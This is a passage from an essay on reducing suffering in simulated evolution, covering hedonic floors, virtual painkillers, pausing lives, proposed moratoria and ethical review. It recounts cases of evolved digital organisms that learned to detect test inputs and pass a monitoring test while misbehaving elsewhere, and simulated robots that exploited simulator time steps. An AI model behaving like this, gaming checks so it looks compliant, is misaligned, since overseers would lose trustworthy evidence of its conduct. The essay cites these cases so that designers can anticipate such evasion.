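Animals that face many dangers need more levels than Mildred does, but the levels can be close together. Steps of 0.1 between 0 and −5 give 50 levels, as many as steps of 4 between 0 and −200. A computer can store far smaller differences than that, but a realistic brain may not be able to use them, because its activity fluctuates at random. If the fluctuations are typically about 0.1, a scratch that feels like −0.05 will often go unnoticed. Dividing all feelings by 40 could therefore ruin a study of how animals deal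 with minor harms, such as parasites they have to keep grooming away.

### Shorter pain

Some of the worst suffering is bad mainly because it lasts. If an infected wound gives a deer a valence of −4 for 300 steps, it adds 1,200 to the total. Suppose the program allows at most 20 consecutive steps below −1 and then raises the valence to −1. The wound then adds 80 for the first 20 steps and 280 for the rest, or 360 in all.

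The lasting pain may have been useful, though, because it kept the deer off the injured leg. A deer that feels better after 20 steps may start running too soon. A simulation with this rule would be a poor guide to how animals recover from injury or look after wounded relatives. It would distort a chase much less, because a chase usually ends before the time limit.

The rule also has a loophole. If a deer's pain eases to −1 for one step after every 20 steps at −4, the count restarts each time, and the deer can spend 286 of the 300 steps at that level. Selection would favour this pattern if deer that kept resting healed better. The program can prevent this by counting bad steps over a longer period, for example by allowing no more than 20 in any 200.

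A limit on suffering over a whole lifetime would be stricter, but it would make a simulated deer's behaviour depend on how much it had already suffered. A deer that had reached the limit would no longer feel anything bad, including fear, so it might walk up to a wolf.

### Switching off experience

Turchin and colleagues suggest another way to remove the worst moments. They think a benevolent AI might simulate the human past, despite how much suffering it contained, if it switched off people's experience whenever pain rose above a certain threshold. During those periods the people would become what philosophers call zombies, beings that behave normally but feel nothing. Afterwards they could have bleak, false memories of pain.

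Suppose a deer spends 80 steps at −2 and 20 steps at −50. These add 160 and 1,000 to the total suffering. Switching off the deer's experience below −5 would leave only the 160, and if the deer behaved exactly the same without experience, the rest of the simulation wouldn't change.

Some evidence suggests that animals can act without feeling an injury. According to Times Higher Education's *When torment is my agony, your itch and his salvation*, soldiers often report that they didn't notice a serious wound until the fighting had died down. The article explains that pain would only hamper someone fighting or running for his life, and that the body makes its own painkillers, called endorphins. But these soldiers were still conscious and presumably frightened, and they felt pain later, whereas a zombie deer would have to function without fear as well as without pain.

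Whether that is possible depends on what produces feeling. If feeling depends on how a brain is wired, the program might spare the deer by switching to an unfolded copy of its brain for the 20 worst steps. If feeling depends on what the brain computes, the copy would be just as terrified. Turchin and colleagues leave open whether zombies, which would act like feeling creatures but feel nothing, are possible.

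Timing is also difficult. The program has to predict that the next step would feel like −50 before the deer feels it. Computing that step in the deer's own brain is too late, because the deer feels it as the step is computed. The program could instead respond to the cause, and switch the deer over when the wolf's jaws close.

The easiest time to let a script control an animal is when the animal is certain to die. A dying deer forms no memories that it will later use and makes few decisions that affect other animals, so a simple script could move its body for the last few time steps. The researcher would lose only the rare cases in which a deer escapes after being caught. Using scripts earlier would lose more scientific information, because an animal's behaviour in its worst moments often determines whether it survives. A researcher who wants to know how agony affects behaviour can't use this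 method.

### Painkillers for simulated brains

Researchers who hope to copy whole brains into software have considered similar measures. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for deciding how to treat virtual animals. Sandberg told Live Science (*Uploading the Mind*) that people will probably not agree on whether software can suffer, so they should assume that an emulated animal may be as sentient as the real one and avoid causing it pain. They could give it virtual painkillers or leave out its pain systems.

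Sandberg expects virtual painkillers to work far better than real ones. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he says one could "literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain". The article points out that this approach assumes pain is an animal's only source of suffering. A simulated deer that felt no pain could still be hungry, terrified or separated from its fawn.

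A painkiller is also easier to design for a copied brain than for an evolved one. Someone who emulates a rat can look up which parts of its brain process pain. After 500 generations of simulated evolution, researchers may not know what any part of the brain does, and the next generation's brains will be slightly different.

Even a copied brain could enter states that scientists don't understand. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a company that trains an emulated human brain, called Emma, to be useful. The company could monitor Emma and block states known to correspond to human suffering. But during training she would often be in states that no normal human brain enters, and neuroscientists might not recognise which of them were bad. The paper adds that the company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, whether or not it prevents the suffering. Building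 Emma with a disabled pain centre would probably impair her in other ways, because it is hard to remove one kind of mental state without affecting the rest of the mind.

How much the painkiller harms the science depends on when the program gives it. If every deer gets it from birth, they will injure themselves repeatedly, as people who can't feel pain do. If the program gives just enough to bring pain back up to −5 whenever it falls lower, the painkiller is a form of clamping and harms the science just as much.

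### Pausing or ending a life in distress

A program that can't make a bad state milder can still stop simulating the organism. If it stops a deer as soon as its valence falls below −5, the deer spends at most one step below that level. Ending the life may deprive the deer of good things later, but the program can save the deer's state instead. Restarting from that state would bring the distress back, so somebody would first have to heal the deer's wound or remove the wolf attacking it.

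Sandberg told Live Science that emulations can be stopped, deleted and restored from backups. A restored emulation loses only its memories since the backup, which he calls a "partial death" and considers less bad than an ordinary one. But MercatorNet quotes him as writing that if it is wrong to pull the plug on a human patient, it is also wrong to do so to an emulation of that patient. This could leave many emulated "patients" in need of care. A simulation that evolved minds as complex as ours would raise the same problem.

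Backups also let the program undo accidents. Suppose one deer in ten breaks a leg. The program could return each injured deer to a moment before the accident and continue with new random numbers. If a tenth of those deer broke a leg again, only 1 per cent of all deer would end up with a broken leg. But selection for strong bones would be much weaker than in nature, and the injured deer would still have felt the first break.

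If the program ends the lives of animals in distress, it creates a new cause of death. Suppose it stops a tenth of all deer before they can breed. A mutation that keeps the monitored variable above −5 would protect its carriers, whether it made them feel better or only changed the variable. If the mutation started in 1 per cent of the deer and had no other effect, it would reach half of them in 44 generations. Any study of how often a trait evolves would be biased towards traits that keep an animal from being stopped.

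The program could compensate by using a surrogate model or a coarse simulation to estimate how many offspring each stopped deer would probably have had, then giving it that many. If the estimate were too low, selection would still favour deer that hid their distress. An estimate that was too high would be worse, because selection would then favour deer that got into distress.

### How evolution gets around a floor

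Clamping removes useful information, since the deer can no longer feel that wolves are worse than the river. A mutation might make the deer's movements depend on another variable, such as a stress hormone, that still rises much higher for wolves. Deer with this mutation would choose the river, survive more often and pass the mutation on. After enough generations, the hormone may do everything severe pain used to do, while the official valence never falls below −5. Whether the deer then suffer depends on whether the new signal feels like anything.

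Selection for such a replacement is strongest when the floor damages behaviour most. If a floor only removes pain that had no effect on behaviour, as it would for Dolores, there is nothing to replace. Dividing all feelings by the same number has this advantage, as long as the organisms can still notice the small ones.

Evolving programs have often got around researchers' rules. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of first-hand accounts. In one, Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms withstand harmful mutations, without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. His system tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

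The copying rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. They had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main environment. He changed the inputs to match those outside the test. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the organisms then evolved to perform them only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

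The test removed organisms that copied quickly while it was running and left those that copied quickly at other times, so the population came to evade it without any intent to deceive. A distress test that ran only in a special enclosure, or only once every hundred steps, could fail in the same way, so a floor has to operate at every step of an organism's real life.

Ofria noticed that his rule had stopped working because he could measure exactly what he cared about. Nobody can measure valence, but the designer of a floor can look for behaviour that the floor should have made impossible. If wolves and the river both feel like −5 and the deer still reliably choose the river, they must be telling the two apart by some variable other than the official valence.

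### Keeping the floor out of the genome

A limit on suffering stored in an organism's genes would soon mutate away if it reduced fitness. The designer can instead build the limit into the simulator, like gravity, so that no mutation can change it. But organisms may still be able to influence how the simulator applies it. Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots in a simulator that saved computing by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During a long time step, part of a robot could sink into the ground before the simulator detected it, and the force that pushed it out again moved the robot along. If a program similarly saved computing by checking simple brains less often, selection could favour brains that counted as simple and suffered between checks.

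An organism can also obey a limit in a way that defeats its purpose. Lehman and colleagues report that a system for evolving repairs to faulty software limited how much processor time each program could use, and that it produced programs that used none because they slept forever. Under a strict rule against distress, animals might evolve to become unresponsive at the first sign of danger. Becoming unresponsive wouldn't help them in a world with real predators, but the behavior could spread if the simulation rescued every animal it found in distress.

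The designer could go further and fix part of the brain's structure, so that every organism has one valence variable and can learn only through it. This would make the floor much harder to evade, although an evolving brain might still use its memory or hormones to carry a second signal. But the simulation could then no longer show how feelings evolve, because the designer would have decided in advance how they work.

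### Which variable carries valence?

A floor doesn't help an organism if it limits the wrong variable. Conscious Entities' *Pain without suffering* (2011) discusses S. Benjamin Fink's argument that pain and its unpleasantness are separate, and that we wrongly treat them as one because they have always occurred together. If he is right, a program could keep every pain signal above −5 without reducing the unpleasantness, or remove the unpleasantness without weakening the signal. The second would be ideal for a designer, because the deer could still tell a scratch from an attack.

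The choice of variable matters even in a simple learning program. Suppose the floor stops rewards from falling below −5. If a deer expects a reward of 10 from a meadow and gets −5, its prediction error is −15, leaving aside any later rewards. So if feelings consist of prediction errors, the deer has felt something three times as bad as the floor allows.

The program could limit prediction errors to −5 as well. Suppose each visit changes the deer's expectation by a tenth of the error. Without the limit, the expectation falls from 10 to about 0 after 11 bad visits. With the limit, this takes 20 visits. The errors add up to about 100 either way, because the expectation has to fall by 10 and each error lowers it by a tenth of its own size. The limit therefore makes the worst visit milder but doesn't reduce the total, and the deer needs almost twice as many visits to learn that the meadow is dangerous.

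Even a floor on the correct variable would limit what a researcher could learn about feeling. If selection would have pushed the pain of a burn to −40 and the floor is −5, the simulation will show many animals at exactly −5. The researcher can infer that stronger pain would have evolved, but not how strong. The researcher can learn more from pains that settle above the floor, at −3 for example, provided that the floor hasn't changed the rest of the animals' lives too much.

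A designer who can't find the right variable could limit the harms themselves, for example by making any attack worse than 20 kill instantly. This requires no knowledge of how the deer's brain works, and no deer can evolve a way around it. But it doesn't guarantee mild feelings. An animal needs its feelings to rank harms and weigh them against each other correctly, and a very wide range of intensities can do this as well as a narrow one. A scratch could therefore evolve to feel like agony even if nothing worse ever happened in the simulation.

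## Do these measures make it acceptable to run the simulation?

If nothing in a simulation can feel, there is little moral reason not to run it. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel allow, however, that artificial life might have value without consciousness, as microbes on another planet might. Deleting a unique ecosystem could then be wrong even if nothing suffered. The decision is harder when the organisms might feel and the designer has only reduced their number or made their lives milder. Some philosophers think nobody should run such simulations yet, while others would allow them under certain conditions.

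### A ban until 2050

Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. *Should we fear* (2018) had already urged European politicians to adopt a moratorium. The argument is that nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons. Artificial consciousness might increase it enormously and irreversibly, and nobody can calculate the risk without a good theory of consciousness or suffering. Metzinger describes evolution on Earth as a first explosion of suffering and wants to prevent a second one in machines. A detailed simulation of evolution would repeat the process that he holds responsible for the first explosion.

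Measures that only make lives better wouldn't satisfy Metzinger's ban, because it covers consciousness itself. Gradients of well-being might prevent suffering even by his own account, but a simulated world of happy deer would still violate the ban. A surrogate model almost certainly wouldn't violate it.

He wants researchers to refine the ban as they learn more, which could mean lifting it before 2050 or extending it. He also admits that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be the first to produce it. Testing a hedonic floor on organisms that can feel would be an example.

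*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls the moratorium unsound as formulated and traces the problem to a category error. Mlsbt (2021), in *The problem of artificial suffering*, thinks the argument for a moratorium works on most views that judge actions by their consequences, not only on Metzinger's view that reducing suffering is more important than increasing happiness. That seems right if we lose little by waiting, since even someone who thinks joy can outweigh suffering has reason to learn more before doing something irreversible.

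A ban also has to be feasible. Dung (*How to deal with risks of AI suffering*, 2023) assumes that a general moratorium on AI research is infeasible at present, because competing states and companies have strong incentives to continue. But he thinks small, local changes to research may still be possible. Refusing to fund detailed simulations of evolution is probably closer to a local change than to a general moratorium.

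### Beings of unclear moral status

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, propose an Excluded Middle Policy, which suggests creating only AIs whose moral status is clear, one way or the other. A being of unclear status leaves people with two bad options. In an example from Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, people who give robots full moral consideration might let five humans die in a fire to save six robots that feel nothing, while people who withhold it might be keeping slaves. Caution is easier to justify here than in many other decisions, because creating such beings is optional and nothing terrible is likely to happen if nobody does.

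The policy against creating organisms whose sentience is unclear is difficult to apply to organisms that evolve. A designer could start with organisms that clearly feel nothing and break the policy as their descendants evolve. Any lineage that evolves from clearly insentient to clearly sentient has to pass through a stage at which its sentience is unclear, so the policy rules out the most direct way to study how feeling evolves. Painless deaths and hedonic floors don't make it clearer whether an organism is sentient. A virtual painkiller might make it less clear by removing behaviour that would have been evidence of feeling.

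However, Schwitzgebel and Garza wrote the policy for AIs that might deserve as much consideration as humans. They are unsure whether a similar policy should apply to AIs comparable to non-human vertebrates, since it is already unclear what people owe real ones. Most organisms in a simulation of evolution would be more like deer than like people. The policy is therefore a stronger objection to simulations meant to produce human-like minds than to others, and it is a guideline that allows exceptions even for those.

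### What creators owe

A researcher might say that simulated organisms have nothing to complain about, because they wouldn't exist without the simulation. Schwitzgebel and Garza consider a version of this argument in which someone builds a robot with a human-like mind for $1,000. The robot costs $10 a month to maintain, and after two years the builder decides to spend that $10 on a magazine subscription instead. The robot objects to being killed for a magazine, and the builder replies that it should be grateful for the time it had.

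One could defend the owner by comparing the robot to a steer that has a happy life and exists only because a rancher plans to kill it for meat. Schwitzgebel and Garza aren't sure how well this argument works for the steer, but they reject it for the robot. They compare its owner to a couple who painlessly kill their child on his ninth birthday so that they can afford a boat. The couple truthfully point out that they would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was 18, but that doesn't excuse them.

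Creating a being may increase what its creator owes it. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel note that artificial beings, like children, don't agree in advance to being vulnerable, and that their makers put them in that position. Someone who runs a simulated world can cause disasters in it, resurrect the dead and return to an earlier save point. Schwitzgebel and Garza think such a person has the obligations of a god, probably including a duty to ensure that the inhabitants don't suffer needlessly. People who buy and launch an AI have similar duties, so a laboratory couldn't escape them by downloading a world someone else designed.

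If this is right, a designer who adds a hedonic floor is only giving the organisms what they are owed. The word "needlessly" still allows suffering that serves a purpose. But a parent takes a child to the dentist for the child's sake, while a simulated deer that suffers for research on wolves gains nothing from it.

### Does a good life excuse the suffering in it?

Schwitzgebel imagines a creator who builds a heaven and a hell and moves artificial beings between them. One of them, Job, protests when sent to hell. The creator answers that Job's pleasures in heaven are enough to make his life worth living, and that Job owes every moment of it to his creator.

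Suppose Job spends 900 steps in heaven at a valence of 3 and 100 steps in hell at −20. The total is 2,700 − 2,000 = 700, so his life is good on balance. But if the creator had paused him for the 100 steps in hell, the total would have been 2,700. Job may be better off than if he had never existed, but that doesn't justify a hell the creator could have left out. The creator might add that he wouldn't have made Job without the chance to torture him, but this is much like the excuse of the couple with the boat.

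A scientist has a stronger justification for running the simulation if the suffering is necessary to answer a serious question. That justification fails if a less harmful method would answer the question equally well.

A population can also have more pleasure than suffering overall while many of its members have bad lives. Suppose that of 1,000 fawns, 100 grow up and have 1,100 units of pleasure and 100 of suffering each. The other 900 starve young, with 50 units of suffering each and no pleasure. The population has 110,000 units of pleasure and 55,000 of suffering. If the program instead painlessly halted the 900 before they went hungry, after 5 units of pleasure each, the totals would be 114,500 units of pleasure and 10,000 of suffering.

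| View | If 900 starve | If the program halts them first |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure minus suffering must be positive | Acceptable (+55,000) | Acceptable (+104,500) |
| The same, but suffering counts three times | Unacceptable (−55,000) | Acceptable (+84,500) |
| Every life must be good on balance | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| No pleasure can outweigh suffering | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

One measure therefore brings three of the four views into agreement, though someone who thinks a painless early death deprives the fawns of something may still object. People who think no pleasure can outweigh suffering would reject the second version too, because the survivors still suffer. They could accept gradients of well-being if these eliminated suffering.

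### Permission with safeguards

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose storing enough information about the most advanced AI systems for people to rebuild them later and improve their lives. Storing simulated organisms instead of deleting them would likewise allow a later generation to compensate them, but it wouldn't undo what they had already suffered.

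Some safeguards depend on knowing what a mind feels. Dung explains that Saad and Bradley recommend building digital minds by copying human brains, because people could then tell which states are likely to be painful. Evolved brains would not have this advantage. Dung adds that knowledge may not be enough to prevent suffering, since factory farming and slavery existed even though people knew they caused it.

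In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas argue that organisations should develop conscious AI only if doing so would contribute significantly to understanding AI consciousness and its risks, and only with effective ways to minimise suffering. They also recommend proceeding in phases and consulting outside experts. A study of how pain evolves might qualify, but a simulation run only to design a better walking robot would not.

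Dung prefers to weigh an AI's interests by the probability that it is sentient. Suppose simulation A has a 5 per cent chance of containing sentient organisms, which would suffer 2,000 units in total, and simulation B has a 40 per cent chance of containing sentient organisms, which would suffer 100 units. The expected suffering is 100 units for A and 40 for B, so preventing A comes first. If nobody can prevent A, people can still try to prevent B. If a hedonic floor cut A's possible suffering to 400 units, its expected suffering would fall to 20, and preventing B would come first.

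A simpler precautionary rule would treat both simulations as sentient unless there was strong evidence that they were not. Dung agrees that missing real suffering is worse than protecting a machine that feels nothing. But he thinks the rule could forbid too much useful research, since it is unclear how much evidence should count as a reason for caution. His own method has a related problem, because somebody has to choose the probabilities.

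### When milder runs lead to more runs

A measure that cuts the suffering in each run by 90 per cent does not reduce total suffering if researchers then do ten times as many runs. Even a 99 per cent cut is cancelled out if they do 100 times as many.

Measures that also save computing are especially likely to lead researchers to run more simulations, which could offset the reduction in suffering. A laboratory that simulates one organism in ten and predicts the fitness of the rest needs about a tenth of the computing per run, so it can run about ten worlds with the same computing. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal in much the same way. The size of the effect depends on demand for simulations. If each run needs a tenth of the computing and causes a tenth of the suffering, total suffering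 falls by 70 per cent when researchers do three times as many runs, but triples when they do 30 times as many.

Hedonic floors and gradients of well-being don't reduce the computing a run needs, but they may make researchers less reluctant to start extra runs. Software is also easy to copy, and *Digital Minds* warns of a possible "very rapid population explosion" if people have incentives to create conscious AI systems.

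The extra runs may still have scientific value, because ten worlds give a more accurate estimate than one, with a standard error about a third as large. Someone might defend the runs on those grounds, but could no longer claim that the measure had reduced suffering.

A yearly limit on a laboratory's total felt life-steps would prevent the rebound in that laboratory. For example, a limit of 800 million would allow one full version of the example run, or ten versions with 80 million each. The limit would have to come down as methods improved, or laboratories might use up whatever it allowed. It also wouldn't stop other laboratories from running more simulations.

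### Humane labels

Claiming that a measure reduces suffering can make a doubtful project easier to approve. Suppose a committee receives 100 proposals that would each cause 100 units of suffering, and approves the ten most valuable. The researchers then add a measure that they say removes 90 per cent of the suffering, and the committee approves 60. If the measure really removes only half, the total rises from 1,000 units to 3,000. Since nobody can measure valence, the committee might never learn that the total had risen.

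Metzinger has seen ethical language used for reassurance. He served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, and says the group removed long-term risks such as artificial suffering from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists saw mention of these risks as a threat to their marketing. He writes that ethics served as "an elegant public decoration" in that marketing.

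Calling a simulation "humane" asserts more than anyone can know. A statement such as "The program kept this variable above −5" is less appealing, but other people can check it. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel recommend designing artificial systems to evoke emotional responses appropriate to their moral status. They worry that manufacturers might give beings with real moral claims limited interfaces so that users don't recognise those claims. A million simulated deer shown only as a line on a graph would have the same problem, even if nobody intended it.

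### What a review would have to check

Reviews of animal experiments offer a model for deciding whether to run the simulation. European law requires an authority to weigh the expected harm to the animals against the expected benefits before a project starts. If the project involves severe suffering, the authority also has to assess afterwards whether the project achieved its aims.

In a review of a simulation, the researcher would first have to state the question it is meant to answer and explain why a surrogate model, a coarse simulation or existing data couldn't answer it. This would be awkward for artificial life researchers who want evolution to surprise them, because they can't say in advance what they expect to learn. They would also struggle to justify how many lives they simulate in detail, since that number depends on how accurate an answer they need.

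Nobody can watch a million simulated organisms, so the program has to monitor them. Metzinger suggests counting the smallest moments in which a system experiences a negative state as its own. The program could count the time steps in each organism's life when the variable thought to represent how good or bad it feels is negative, but organisms might evolve to suffer without affecting that variable. Inspectors would therefore need access to the organisms' brains and behaviour as well as the totals.

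The researcher should also decide beforehand when to stop. A run could end if suffering appeared to exceed the approved limit, or if organisms showed signs of sentience that the application hadn't mentioned. It could also end once the answer was accurate enough. Suppose a researcher planned 100 worlds because they expected good eyesight to evolve in 20 per cent of them. If the real figure was 5 per cent, about 30 worlds would give the same accuracy. Stopping in response to early results can bias the estimate, so the rule should require a minimum number of worlds and the analysis should account for the early stopping.

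Publication matters more than usual, because repeating a run to check it could repeat the suffering. At one kilobyte per life-step, a complete record of the example run's billion life-steps would fill a terabyte, which other researchers could easily store and study. Publishing failed runs would keep others from repeating them. Some details might have to stay private, however. Metzinger cites the writer Magnus Vinding's warning that a better understanding of suffering could help malicious people cause it.

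Even a careful procedure depends on the people who apply it. In *Reliability of Protocol Reviews for Animal Research* (2001), Scott Plous and Harold Herzog had other committees review 150 proposals that 50 American animal research committees had already reviewed. The two sets of decisions agreed no more often than chance would predict, even for painful procedures. People reviewing proposals to simulate animals would have even less evidence about pain.

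Dung suggests that such judgements could be made somewhat better by having a varied group of experts discuss how likely a system is to be sentient, give probabilities and explain their reasons, so that others could find mistakes. If one expert said 30 per cent because the deer on the screen looked frightened, the others could point out that the animation was separate from the deer's brain. But he doesn't think a vote could make the suffering legitimate, because the beings that might suffer can't take part in it.
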